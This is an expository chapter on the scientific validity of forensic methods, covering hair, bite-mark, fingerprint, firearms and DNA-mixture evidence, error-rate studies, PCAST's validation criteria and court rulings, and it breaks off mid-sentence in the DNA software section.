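By March 2015, reviewers had read the transcripts of 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had incriminated the defendant, and had found errors in 257 (96%). According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement by the four organizations, at least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the testimony contained errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of those 33 defendants had already been executed, and five had died on death row of other causes. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports.

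Newspapers often took the 96% to mean that the hair matches were wrong, but it measures only how often examiners overstated the evidence. An examiner who said that a hair could only be the defendant's made an error under the review's rules even if it did come from the defendant. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, point out that the figure is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 100%. They also complain that the FBI never published its methods, the transcripts or even the names of the cases, so outsiders cannot repeat the review.

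By 2018, reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%) but in only 856 of 1,729 written laboratory reports (50%). Testimony was longer than the reports, which followed templates, and this may explain some of the gap. The cases probably also differed, since many of the reports seem to come from guilty pleas. Cole and colleagues think the most likely cause is the wish to win the trial. At an FBI conference in 1985, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest had already complained of experts who wrote that hairs "could have shared a common origin" and then testified that they had never seen two people's hairs look alike.

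Cole and colleagues then asked whether local examiners, many of whom the FBI had trained in two-week courses, had copied the Bureau's language. They applied the review's rules to exonerations in which hair comparison had incriminated the defendant. State and local examiners overstated the evidence in 39% of their cases. In the other 61%, the examiner gave testimony the FBI would call appropriate, such as that the hair was "consistent with" the defendant's, and the jury still convicted an innocent person.

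New York juries wrongly convicted Kevin Richardson and other teenagers over the 1989 attack on a jogger in Central Park. The hair expert said only that hairs on Richardson's clothing "could have" come from the victim, but the prosecutor told the jury that they "matched". After DNA evidence cast doubt on the convictions, an FBI unit chief said that the hairs had never been suitable for comparison. Better wording by experts would not have prevented the overstatement, because lawyers were free to strengthen their testimony.

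The Justice Department had missed an earlier chance. A task force examined doubtful FBI laboratory work from the 1990s until 2004, but in hair and fiber cases it looked at only one examiner, Michael Malone. It alerted prosecutors but was not required to tell defendants, and it never published its findings, according to a Washington Post story that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto reprinted as *Convicted defendants left uninformed of forensic flaws found by Justice Dept*. Malone had testified in 1982 against Donald Gates, who was not exonerated until 2009. The FBI urged the states to audit their own examiners, but at most 17 had begun by 2023, and none had published results.

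### What the examiner already knew

Contextual bias occurs when irrelevant information changes an examiner's conclusion. Hair and bite mark comparisons are vulnerable to it. A hair examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may dismiss a difference in color as ordinary variation within one person's hair, when she might otherwise have excluded him because of it.

In 1987, Larry Miller tested whether the way evidence is presented affects hair comparison. He asked people trained in the method to match crime-scene hairs to samples, none of which came from the true source. When they received one suspect's hair and an account of the case, as laboratories usually did, they wrongly declared a match about 30% of the time. The error rate fell to about 4% when they received hairs from several people and no hint about which one the police suspected.

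The experiment with the supposed Mayfield prints suggested that fingerprint examiners can be swayed too. In a 2006 follow-up, Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave six examiners pairs of prints that each had already judged in real cases. Some pairs came with a detail about the case, such as a confession. Four of the six examiners contradicted at least one of their own earlier conclusions. A few of these reversals involved pairs with no added detail, so bias did not explain all of the inconsistency.

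DNA analysis leaves less to judgment, but a sample that mixes several people's DNA can be hard to interpret. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian showed DNA data from a gang rape in Georgia to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude a particular man. Only one of the 17 agreed, while four called the data inconclusive and 12 excluded him. Different laboratory rules might account for part of the disagreement, since the original analysts did not take part in a controlled experiment.

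Some forensic experts need background information about a case. A pathologist, for example, can hardly judge a cause of death without knowing where the body lay. An examiner comparing two hairs, two prints, or a bruise and a set of teeth doesn't need this information, but police routinely supplied it along with the samples.

### Bite marks and Charles McCrory

DNA tests could seldom check a bite mark directly, because they depended on someone having collected saliva. In the few cases where biological evidence survived, the dentists did badly. The National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2017) counts 10 DNA exonerations that involved bite marks. In half of them, the defendant was convicted even though a defense expert had reached the correct conclusion.

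Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty then tested the more basic skill of recognizing a bite mark. In a study published in 2016, they showed photographs of 100 injuries to 39 analysts certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, of whom 38 finished. The analysts first judged whether each photograph held enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite, and they all gave the same answer for four of the 100 injuries. They then judged whether it was a bite and whether it showed distinct arches and tooth marks. At least 90% of the analysts agreed on all three answers for just eight injuries.

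The study measured agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew the true cause of each injury. Analysts who all agreed might all have been wrong. But when analysts disagree about whether a mark is a bite, some of them must be mistaken, and they can't identify the biter more reliably than they can identify the bite.

In 1985 someone beat Julie Bonds to death in her home in Andalusia, Alabama. Police arrested Charles McCrory, the husband she was separating from. The main evidence was two small marks on her body. Richard Souviron, a forensic dentist who had helped to identify Ted Bundy six years earlier, told the jury that they matched McCrory's teeth. Alabama Public Radio (2024) puts the marks on her left shoulder, while CBS News puts them on her upper right arm.

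McCrory's trial lawyer, Larry Grissett, had brought a dentist, who listened to Souviron and told Grissett that nobody could say that, according to *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026). The jury convicted McCrory, and he received a life sentence.

Nearly 35 years later, Souviron wrote in an affidavit that he "fully" recanted his testimony and that there was no way to link the marks positively to any one person. The Intercept's *A Bogus Bite Mark Sent Him to Prison for Murder* (2022) reported that, on the eve of a hearing about the new evidence, a prosecutor offered to release McCrory if he would admit the killing. McCrory refused. The state judge denied him a new trial even though Souviron had disowned the central evidence, and in July 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

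On September 21, 2026, federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. vacated McCrory's conviction. He called the case against McCrory "thin" and bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable", and wrote that no court would admit the evidence today. He gave the state six months to retry McCrory or release him. The Alabama attorney general's office asked the judge to reconsider. McCrory's lawyers had requested bond, but he was still in prison in late October.

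Huffaker's ruling is not yet an exoneration because it concerns the evidence and does not declare McCrory innocent. It came 41 years after the trial and about five years after the hearing on Souviron's recantation. According to UVA Today, Garrett blames delays like this partly on finality, the legal principle that a closed case should normally stay closed, which makes old evidence hard to challenge. In Louisiana, a jury sent Jimmie Chris Duncan to death row in 1998 for killing his girlfriend's young daughter, partly on bite-mark evidence. About 27 years later, in April 2025, a judge set the conviction aside after hearing testimony that the analysis was "not scientifically defensible", ProPublica reported, and Duncan left prison that November.

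### Are exonerations a biased sample?

Morgan's study for the National Institute of Justice goes beyond DNA cases. He reviewed 1,391 forensic examinations and found at least one error connected with 891 of them. He sorts the errors into five types: a misleading laboratory report, a wrong match or classification, faulty testimony, an error by a lawyer or judge, and a failure to collect, examine or report evidence. The institute breaks the results down by method, and the types of error differ from one method to another.

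| Method | Examinations | With at least one error of any type | With a wrong match or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Blood typing | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Firearms | 66 | 39% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |

Bite-mark errors were nearly all wrong identifications. Morgan notes that the dentists were almost always independent consultants, outside any laboratory that could have enforced standards. Hair errors were more often in the testimony, most of which had met the standards of its day. DNA errors usually came from early techniques or mixed samples.

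Defenders of forensic science object that all such percentages, like Morgan's figures for fingerprints, come from cases selected because they went wrong. Garrett and Neufeld concede this about their own sample. About 93% of their trials involved a sexual assault, most dated from the 1980s, and all ended in the conviction of an innocent person, so their 60% figure doesn't measure how often experts overstate evidence in ordinary trials.

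The forensic evidence may also have mattered less than it seems. The National Institute of Justice's 2017 review examined 133 DNA exonerations with a forensic factor and found only three in which it was the sole factor. Of the 61 with hair evidence, 59 also had a mistaken eyewitness. The figure of 133 is itself open to dispute, since the Innocence Project counted 157 such cases in the same pool of exonerations. The two counts differ, for example, on the case of Steven Avery in Wisconsin. The examiner in his case agreed under cross-examination that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible".

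The review adds that 83% of these convictions date from before 1991 and suggests that laboratory accreditation may have helped since. That is possible, but DNA testing replaced blood typing and much hair comparison in the same years. Exonerations also come late, on average about nine years after the conviction.

Other evidence doesn't depend on exonerations, which partly answers the objection. The FBI reviewed trials in which hair evidence had incriminated the defendant, whether or not he was innocent, and Houck and Budowle used ordinary laboratory work. Freeman and Pretty used no convictions at all. Jon Gould and his colleagues also added a comparison group that earlier studies lacked, "near misses" in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but dropped the case or lost at trial. Misinterpreted forensic evidence was one of 10 factors that distinguished wrongful convictions from near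 misses.

The sample also leaves out errors that DNA testing cannot expose. DNA can clear someone only if the criminal left biological material and somebody kept it. Robbers seldom leave semen, and the gunman in a drive-by shooting may leave no trace, so people wrongly convicted of such crimes have much less chance of proving their innocence. Garrett and Neufeld say that their cases might or might not be a small part of a larger problem.

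Exonerations therefore can't establish whether the error rate was high or low. They do show that innocent people went to prison on this evidence and that trials, appeals and professional standards failed to prevent it. Prosecutors had no error rate to give juries for bite mark or hair comparisons.

### What went wrong

1. Nobody had measured how often the method produced a false match.
2. Experts gave testimony stronger than their data allowed, and prosecutors strengthened it again.
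3. Examiners knew which answer the police expected.
4. Courts relied on earlier decisions to admit the evidence, without asking for proof that the method worked.
5. Defendants lacked the money, experts and information to test the evidence.
6. No one routinely reviewed old cases after a method or an examiner had proved unreliable.

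## Validation standards after 2009

DNA testing exposed wrongful convictions one at a time. Congress asked for a wider review, which the National Academy of Sciences published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The report found that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to one particular person or object. Prosecutors were using bite marks and firearms matches without a measured error rate. Too little was known about how much guns vary to say how many points of similarity an examiner needs to match a bullet to a particular gun.

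The committee put most of the blame on the system. Laboratories had different training requirements and few common standards, and many of their methods had little research to support them. The committee recommended an independent national institute of forensic science, which Congress never created. The Justice Department set up an advisory commission but let it lapse in 2017. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, began organizing committees to write standards.

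The 2009 committee called for validation but did not specify a detailed test for it. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more was needed. PCAST set out a test in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016).

### PCAST's test

PCAST split validity into two parts that correspond to two clauses of Rule 702. Foundational validity corresponds to the clause on reliable methods. It requires suitable studies showing that the method is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer on the same samples), reproducible (different examiners reach the same answer) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the method's use. To establish accuracy, researchers must measure both the false positive rate and the sensitivity, the share of same-source pairs that examiners correctly match.

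When every step follows a rule so exact that a machine could carry it out, as in DNA profiling of one person's blood, scientists can check the steps one by one. PCAST calls these methods objective. An examiner comparing fingerprints, bullets or bite marks decides for herself which features matter and how much similarity is enough, and nobody can inspect that judgment directly. PCAST therefore required black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners samples with known answers and count the errors. It set these conditions:

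- Many examiners judge many samples, which resemble those in real cases in quality and come from relevant populations.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis beforehand and don't change them after seeing the results.
- People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can obtain the data, software and results.
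- Separate groups carry out more than one study and reach similar conclusions.

The comparisons must also be independent of one another. In four widely cited firearms studies, examiners matched fired bullets or cartridge cases to a set of guns that always included the right one, so an examiner could get every answer right by choosing the closest match. Examiners in those studies made two false positives in 10,207 conclusive answers. When researchers in Miami left out the right gun for two of the 15 samples, examiners made four false positives in 192 conclusive answers on those samples, or about 2%.

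Validity as applied corresponds to Rule 702's requirement that a method be reliably applied to the case. The examiner must have shown, on tests with known answers, that she can use the method, and outsiders must be able to check from her notes whether she applied it reliably in the case. She must also tell the court the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, show that the study samples resembled the evidence in the case, and claim nothing stronger than the studies support.

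PCAST had doubts about the existing proficiency tests. The president of the leading American test supplier had told a federal commission, "Easy tests are favored by the community." Examiners also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, as Houston's laboratory had begun to do, but thought it too early to require this.

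Experience could not replace any of these measurements. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the Bureau knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. That rate is correct only if the Bureau knew of every mistake. Jurors may well believe such numbers. In an experiment by the law professor Jonathan Koehler, mock jurors guessed that examiners wrongly match fingerprints once in 5.5 million comparisons, and hairs or bite marks once in a million.

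### Fingerprints: 1 in 306, or 1 in 18

Bradford Ulery and colleagues, including scientists at the FBI Laboratory, published the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners in 2011. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, with 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They made the different-finger pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million prints and picking one of the closest wrong candidates, the kind of comparison the FBI got wrong in the Mayfield case.

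Examiners first decided whether a print was good enough to use, then chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. They made six false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of different fingers, or 1 in 604. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-finger pairs. PCAST recommended telling jurors that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306, because six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

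The reasoning is easiest to see when a study finds no errors at all. Suppose examiners judge 300 different-source pairs and get every one right. If their true false positive rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

By convention, statisticians set the upper limit on an error rate at the rate that would produce so good a result only 5% of the time. For zero errors in 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. A true rate of 0.5% would produce no errors in 22% of such studies, so the result can hardly rule it out. When a study finds no errors, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials, unless the study is very small. The limit is 3% for zero errors in 100 trials and 26% for zero in 10.

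PCAST's other figure comes from a study by the Miami-Dade police. Fingerprint examiners from across the United States made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors. Without those, the upper limit falls to 1 in 73. PCAST refused to drop them, because researchers who are allowed to discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. Clerical errors in casework can also lead to wrongful imprisonment.

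But a laboratory may catch the error before it reaches court. The Justice Department believed that the FBI's checks would have revealed an error rate as high as the Miami study's. In that study, second examiners reviewed 15 of the 42 false identifications and confirmed none. They judged 13 to be exclusions and two inconclusive. By the same calculation as before, that result is compatible with second examiners confirming up to 18% of such errors. Checking probably helps a lot, but PCAST was right that nobody had measured how much, especially when the second examiner knows what the first decided.

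Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. So an examiner who identifies a suspect will sometimes decline to do so when shown the same prints again, even without outside influence.

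PCAST found fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but with a false positive rate much higher than jurors expect. It applied its own conditions leniently, since the two main studies came from the FBI and a police department, which both have a stake in fingerprint evidence. The police department's study had also not appeared in a journal. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree, which fits evidence like this better.

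### Firearms and the inconclusive answers

A gun scratches and dents the ammunition it fires. The examiner first checks features shared by all guns of a model, such as the caliber and the number of grooves in the barrel. If these agree, she looks for finer marks that she thinks only one gun would leave. The examiners' professional association lets her declare a common source when there is "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that a different source is a "practical impossibility". PCAST pointed out that this is circular, since the examiner decides when a different source is practically impossible.

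As of 2016, only one firearms study met PCAST's design standards. For that study, researchers at the Ames Laboratory, a federal laboratory in Iowa, fired cartridges from 25 new Ruger pistols and gave each of 218 examiners 15 separate problems, 10 of which involved different guns. In 2,178 comparisons of different guns, the examiners made 1,421 correct eliminations and 22 false matches, and called the other 735 inconclusive. The error rate for these comparisons is 1.0% if inconclusive results count as correct, 1.5% if they are excluded, and 34.8% if they count as errors.

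| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% (1 in 99) |
| Left out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) |
| Counted as wrong | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% (about 1 in 3) |

PCAST left out inconclusive results when it estimated the false positive rate, because jurors usually hear about conclusive results. This gave an upper limit of 1 in 46. PCAST described a hypothetical method that produced 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct results in 1,000 tests. Reporting an error rate of 1% for this method would be misleading, because every conclusive result was wrong.

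*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that researchers who run black-box studies almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. Examiners defend this by arguing that some marks carry too little information, so declining to answer is the right response. That is reasonable for a mangled bullet, but unless someone establishes which samples in a study are too poor to judge, an examiner can avoid every hard question without penalty. The same examiner may be more willing to give a definite answer in a real case, when detectives are waiting for one.

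Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, makes the same criticism of a study of handwriting examiners. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises that study's false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. The dispute matters less for this study because a much smaller share of its answers were inconclusive.

Counting inconclusive answers as errors overstates the rate of false matches, because an examiner who says "inconclusive" has not declared a match. But leaving them out can distort the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often examiners declare a match among all pairs, including the inconclusive ones. In the Ames study, examiners matched 1,075 of 1,090 same-gun pairs (98.6%) and 22 of 2,178 different-gun pairs (1.0%), so a match had a likelihood ratio of about 98. The same calculation would show the flaw in PCAST's hypothetical method, which never gives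 a correct match and so has a likelihood ratio of zero.

In the full counts, examiners gave an inconclusive answer for only 11 of the same-gun pairs, about 1%, but for 34% of the different-gun pairs. An inconclusive answer in that study was therefore about 33 times more probable if a different gun had fired the cartridge. A jury would probably treat the answer as neutral, when it may be good evidence for the defendant. Some laboratories set a very high bar for eliminating a gun, so they could report evidence of innocence as inconclusive, and jurors could then disregard it.

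Examiners can also give more of one answer and fewer of another by changing how much similarity they require. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that little is known about where examiners set this threshold in casework. An examiner who declares matches more readily in casework than in a validation study will have a higher false positive rate than the study found.

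Eliminations also need testing, as *The Neglected Error* (2024) argues. If only two guns could have fired a bullet, an examiner who wrongly eliminates one has in effect identified the other.

Error rates vary greatly among examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Those five were wrong on about 40% of the roughly 50 different-gun pairs they judged, while the rest made roughly one false match in 1,000. The average of 1 in 66 describes neither group. Only individual testing can show which kind of examiner testified against a defendant.

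A later study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons in total, using guns and steel ammunition chosen to make the task hard. It estimated lower false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper limits of 1.42% and 1.57%. About four-fifths of the examiners made no errors. The study partly meets the need for a second study that PCAST had identified.

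Examiners volunteer for the black-box studies that measure forensic error rates, and some leave many questions unanswered. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* estimates that a reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after adjusting for the missing answers, even with inconclusive answers counted as correct. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not new tests, and the studies' organizers had not released the data needed to check which examiners skipped which questions. It would be rash to tell a jury that the error rate is 8.4%, or to cite 0.4% without mentioning the missing answers.

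### The objections to PCAST

Prosecutors and police laboratories immediately attacked PCAST's conclusions. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest American organization of prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to dispute the report's logic. The FBI agreed in its *Comments on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2016) that forensic science needs high standards. But the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked many published studies that seemed to meet its criteria.

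PCAST (2017) wrote in an addendum to its report that it had asked the Justice Department and others for the missing studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In December 2016 the Justice Department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer. No one supplied a black-box study that established the validity of bite-mark comparison.

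Some forensic scientists objected that medicine also relies on judgment where evidence is lacking. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule requires them to prove their methods reliable first. Fingerprint specialists argued more persuasively that an obsession with black-box studies could use up the money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST agreed that objective techniques would now be the better investment for methods already tested, but insisted that experts should not testify using a method until it had been tested.

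Firearms specialists defended the studies in which examiners sorted sets of ammunition, because examiners often begin casework by sorting what police collect at a scene. PCAST answered that jurors hear a different claim, that a particular gun fired a particular bullet, and that the sorting studies don't test this claim properly.

In January 2021 the Justice Department published a fuller attack on the PCAST report, which several courts had by then cited when limiting firearms testimony. The Department argued that examiners compare features by eye and describe the result in words, so their work is not measurement and the standards of measurement science don't apply. The vision scientist Thomas Albright answered this argument in *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception*. Whether the work is called measurement matters little, as Temple Law School's *"Trumpian" Forensics* (2021)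 pointed out. An examiner who says that two bullets came from one gun is either right or wrong, and researchers can count how often she is wrong even if she compares them by eye.

The Department also denied that a method can be validated only by meeting a single list of conditions, and accused PCAST of departing from its own list. The objection has some merit, given how PCAST treated the fingerprint studies. But the Department would have needed to show that less demanding study designs give accurate error rates, and the studies that always included the right gun suggest that such designs can give very misleading ones.

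Its last objection was that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. The five error-prone examiners in the Ames study support this. Such variation is a good reason to test each examiner and to study poor samples separately from clear ones, but it does not justify withholding error rates from jurors, who would be left with guesses like one in 5.5 million.

In June 2021 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, used Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021) to ask the Department to retract the statement.

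### NIST reviews bite marks

PCAST found that bite-mark comparison was far from foundationally valid. The few existing studies usually reported false positive rates above 10%. PCAST thought the method was unlikely to be fixed and advised against spending much on trying. It also recommended that NIST, which has no role in prosecutions, regularly review forensic methods.

Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Bitemark Analysis*, NIST's review of the published research, that the field lacked a sufficient scientific foundation. Forensic Resource Counsel's *Bitemark Analysis* (2023) quotes the finding that three assumptions lacked support: the two old ones about teeth and skin, and a third that analysts can accurately capture and interpret the identifying details. NIST made only minor changes to the draft it had published in 2022.

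In AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, forensic dentists accused the reviewers of misusing terms and overgeneralizing, and said that inviting dentists with a range of views to comment on the main findings could have prevented this. Dentists might well have improved the wording or the recommendations, but overturning the main finding would require studies in which analysts correctly identified biters, which PCAST had already requested without success.

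Soon after the review, the NIST-supported body that coordinates forensic standards changed the responsibilities of its dental subcommittee. According to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), the subcommittee no longer develops standards for recognizing, comparing or identifying bite marks. It therefore cannot give the method an official standard that a court could mistake for proof of accuracy.

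### What the courts did

These reviews do not bind judges. PCAST said that admissibility was a matter for the courts, and trial judges have often admitted the evidence while limiting how strongly experts may describe it.

The most important firearms ruling is *Abruquah v. State* (2023), from the Supreme Court of Maryland. A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murdering his roommate after a firearms examiner testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from Abruquah's revolver. By four votes to three, the court held that studies of examiners' accuracy did not support that testimony. The majority was troubled by the examiners' inconclusive answers in those studies and by the differences between test conditions and casework. It would have allowed the examiner to say that the marks on the bullets were consistent with those the revolver makes, and it ordered a new trial.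 The dissenting justices thought the trial judge was entitled to admit the opinion.

The ruling stops an expert from claiming more than the studies support, which is half of PCAST's test for validity as applied. But it still lets the jury hear "consistent with" without an error rate. Hair examiners had often used that phrase in trials that convicted innocent people. Jurors who hear that the marks are consistent with the revolver would better understand the strength of that evidence if they also heard that examiners wrongly match about one in 66 pairs of different guns.

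Despite the reviews, no American court had ruled bite-mark evidence inadmissible more than a year after NIST's final report. Judge Huffaker condemned the method in the McCrory case, but he was deciding an old case and did not set a rule for new ones. Other judges can still cite precedents that began with *Marx*.

Kentucky's courts treated hair comparison similarly. In *Johnson v. Commonwealth*, a murder defendant asked for a hearing on the method after Kentucky replaced the Frye test with Daubert. The state's Supreme Court allowed the evidence without a hearing because courts had long accepted the method. A judge interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* summed up the court's reasoning as "no one ever challenged it, so it must be good science".

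### The 2023 amendment to Rule 702

An amendment to Rule 702 that took effect on December 1, 2023 tried to stop some federal judges from letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly. Those judges had reasoned that these questions affected only the weight of the testimony. The amended rule expressly requires the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's conditions. The drafting committee explained that this had always been the law and that many courts had applied it wrongly.

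The other change concerns overstatement. The old text required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method, and the new one requires that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. The judge must now examine the expert's claim as well as the steps, because an examiner might follow every step correctly and then claim a certainty the method can't provide. In notes accompanying the amendment, the committee told forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when a method is subjective, and judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

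This brings the rule close to PCAST's idea of validity as applied. The rule doesn't adopt PCAST's conditions for black-box studies, so a judge can still find a method reliable on weaker evidence. It also helps only if the defense lawyer objects and the judge asks for the numbers.

### Software that changes after testing

PCAST's definition would make most forensic software objective, because a computer follows its instructions without judgment. Researchers can check a program step by step if it follows rules written by people. But a machine-learning program adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit example data, and few of those numbers correspond to a step that anyone could check. Researchers therefore have to test such a program as they would test an examiner, on samples with known answers.

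In some ways software is easier to test. A program can judge a million pairs overnight without tiring or being influenced by what the police hope to hear, and many programs give the same answer for the same pair every time. PCAST's other conditions apply almost unchanged. The test samples must resemble the evidence, which in face recognition may be a dark, tilted image from a security camera. Someone other than the developer should also test the program, as PCAST said of DNA-mixture programs. If a person makes the final decision, as fingerprint examiners do after a database search, researchers must test the person and the program together.

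PCAST's conditions don't directly address software updates. A black-box study tests one version of a program in one configuration. The company may then retrain the program on new data, change the score at which the program reports a match, or fix a bug. Any of these changes can alter the false positive rate, even when the company was trying to improve something else. An update can also change every copy of a program at once, whereas human examiners change at different times.

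Suppose version 1 of a matching tool made two false matches in 2,000 different-source pairs, a rate of 0.1%. The company retrains it to find more true matches, tests version 2 on 30 different-source pairs and sees no errors. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of 9.5%, almost a hundred times the rate for version 1. The study of version 1 can't be used as evidence of version 2's error rate unless somebody shows that the two versions perform alike on this kind of sample.

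The simplest remedy is to rerun all 2,000 pairs after each change that could affect the results, which takes little effort with software. However, if the developers have used those pairs to find and fix faults, version 2 may do well on them and badly on new ones. An independent laboratory should therefore keep some test samples secret from the developers and replace them from time to time.

The FBI's quality standards for DNA laboratories require new validation after a major revision to software that interprets results, but only a functional test after a minor one. Classifying a revision can be difficult, since a one-line change to a threshold may affect results more than a complete redesign of the user interface. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Forensic agencies could do the same,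 which would extend PCAST's demand that study designs be fixed in advance.

A court needs to know at least which version and settings of a tool produced the result and which version the researchers tested. If they differ, the party offering the result should have to show that the change did not matter. Rule 702 already gives judges grounds to demand this when an expert presents the result, and a draft Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert.

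## Software for DNA mixtures, fingerprints and bullets

Software has changed forensic casework most in the interpretation of DNA mixtures. Laboratories nearly always agree about a good sample from one person, but mixtures left room for the kind of judgment that divided the 17 analysts who looked at the Georgia rape evidence. Mixtures are also much more common now, because laboratories can get a profile from the few skin cells that someone leaves on a gun, and other people have often touched the same gun.

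Probabilistic genotyping software computes a likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture. The two best-known commercial programs are TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which forensic scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed. EuroForMix is a free alternative. The programs replace an analyst's impression with a calculation that other people can repeat, but the analyst still makes several of the decisions that determine the result.

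### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A standard DNA test examines about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short sequence such as GATA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and sometimes the two are the same. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, sorts the copies by length and plots them on a chart, where each allele appears as a peak. More DNA produces a taller peak. One person normally produces at most two peaks at a locus, so a third or fourth suggests a second person.

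The chart contains errors. Copying errors sometimes produce a small false peak, called stutter, beside a real one. If a person left only a few cells, one of their alleles may not appear (drop-out). A stray fragment of DNA may add an allele that belongs to nobody in the mixture (drop-in). Contributors may also share alleles. According to *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, an expert has to judge which peaks are artifacts and estimate the number of contributors, which is always unknown.

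The analyst then chooses two competing hypotheses, for example that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, and that it came from two unknown people. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed peaks are under each hypothesis.

Suppose two people contributed and the chart shows alleles A, B, C and D at one locus. The suspect has A and B. If he contributed, the other person must have C and D. The chance that a random person has them is 2 × pC × pD, where pC and pD are the frequencies of those alleles in the population. The 2 is there because C could have come from either parent, with D from the other.

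If two unknown people contributed, they could have divided the alleles as AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. Either person could have either pair, which makes six arrangements. Each has a probability of 4 × pA × pB × pC × pD, so together they come to 24 × pA × pB × pC × pD. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

likelihood ratio = (2 × pC × pD) ÷ (24 × pA × pB × pC × pD) = 1 ÷ (12 × pA × pB)

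If A and B each have a frequency of 0.1, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.3. In a clean sample from one person, the same two alleles would give 1 ÷ (2 × pA × pB), or 50. The second person's DNA therefore weakens the evidence against the suspect at this locus by a factor of about six.

Peak heights can restore the strength that DNA evidence loses in a mixture. A person contributes roughly equal amounts of his two alleles, so his two peaks should be about the same height. Suppose two people left alleles A, B, C and D, and the A and B peaks are three times as tall as the C and D peaks. The person who left more DNA then almost certainly has A and B, because a division into AC and BD would give each person one tall peak and one short one. If every allele has a frequency of 0.1, the likelihood ratio for a suspect with A and B rises from 8.3 to nearly 50 when the analyst uses the heights and asks whether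 he left the larger share. The heights can also protect an innocent suspect who has A and C. His ratio would be the same 8.3 if the calculation ignored the heights, but it falls close to zero when they are included. If the two people left equal amounts of DNA, all four peaks are about the same height and the heights add very little.

A real sample may contain DNA from four or five people, in unknown proportions and partly degraded, which leaves far too many possibilities to work through by hand. STRmix uses a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, according to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*. The program starts with a guess at each person's alleles, share of the DNA and level of degradation, and calculates the peaks that this guess would produce. It then alters the guess slightly and compares the new predicted peaks with the real ones. The program usually keeps a change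 that improves the fit, and occasionally keeps one that worsens it, which stops it from settling too early on one explanation. After a great many rounds, the time it has spent on each combination of alleles becomes that combination's weight. The likelihood ratio is then:

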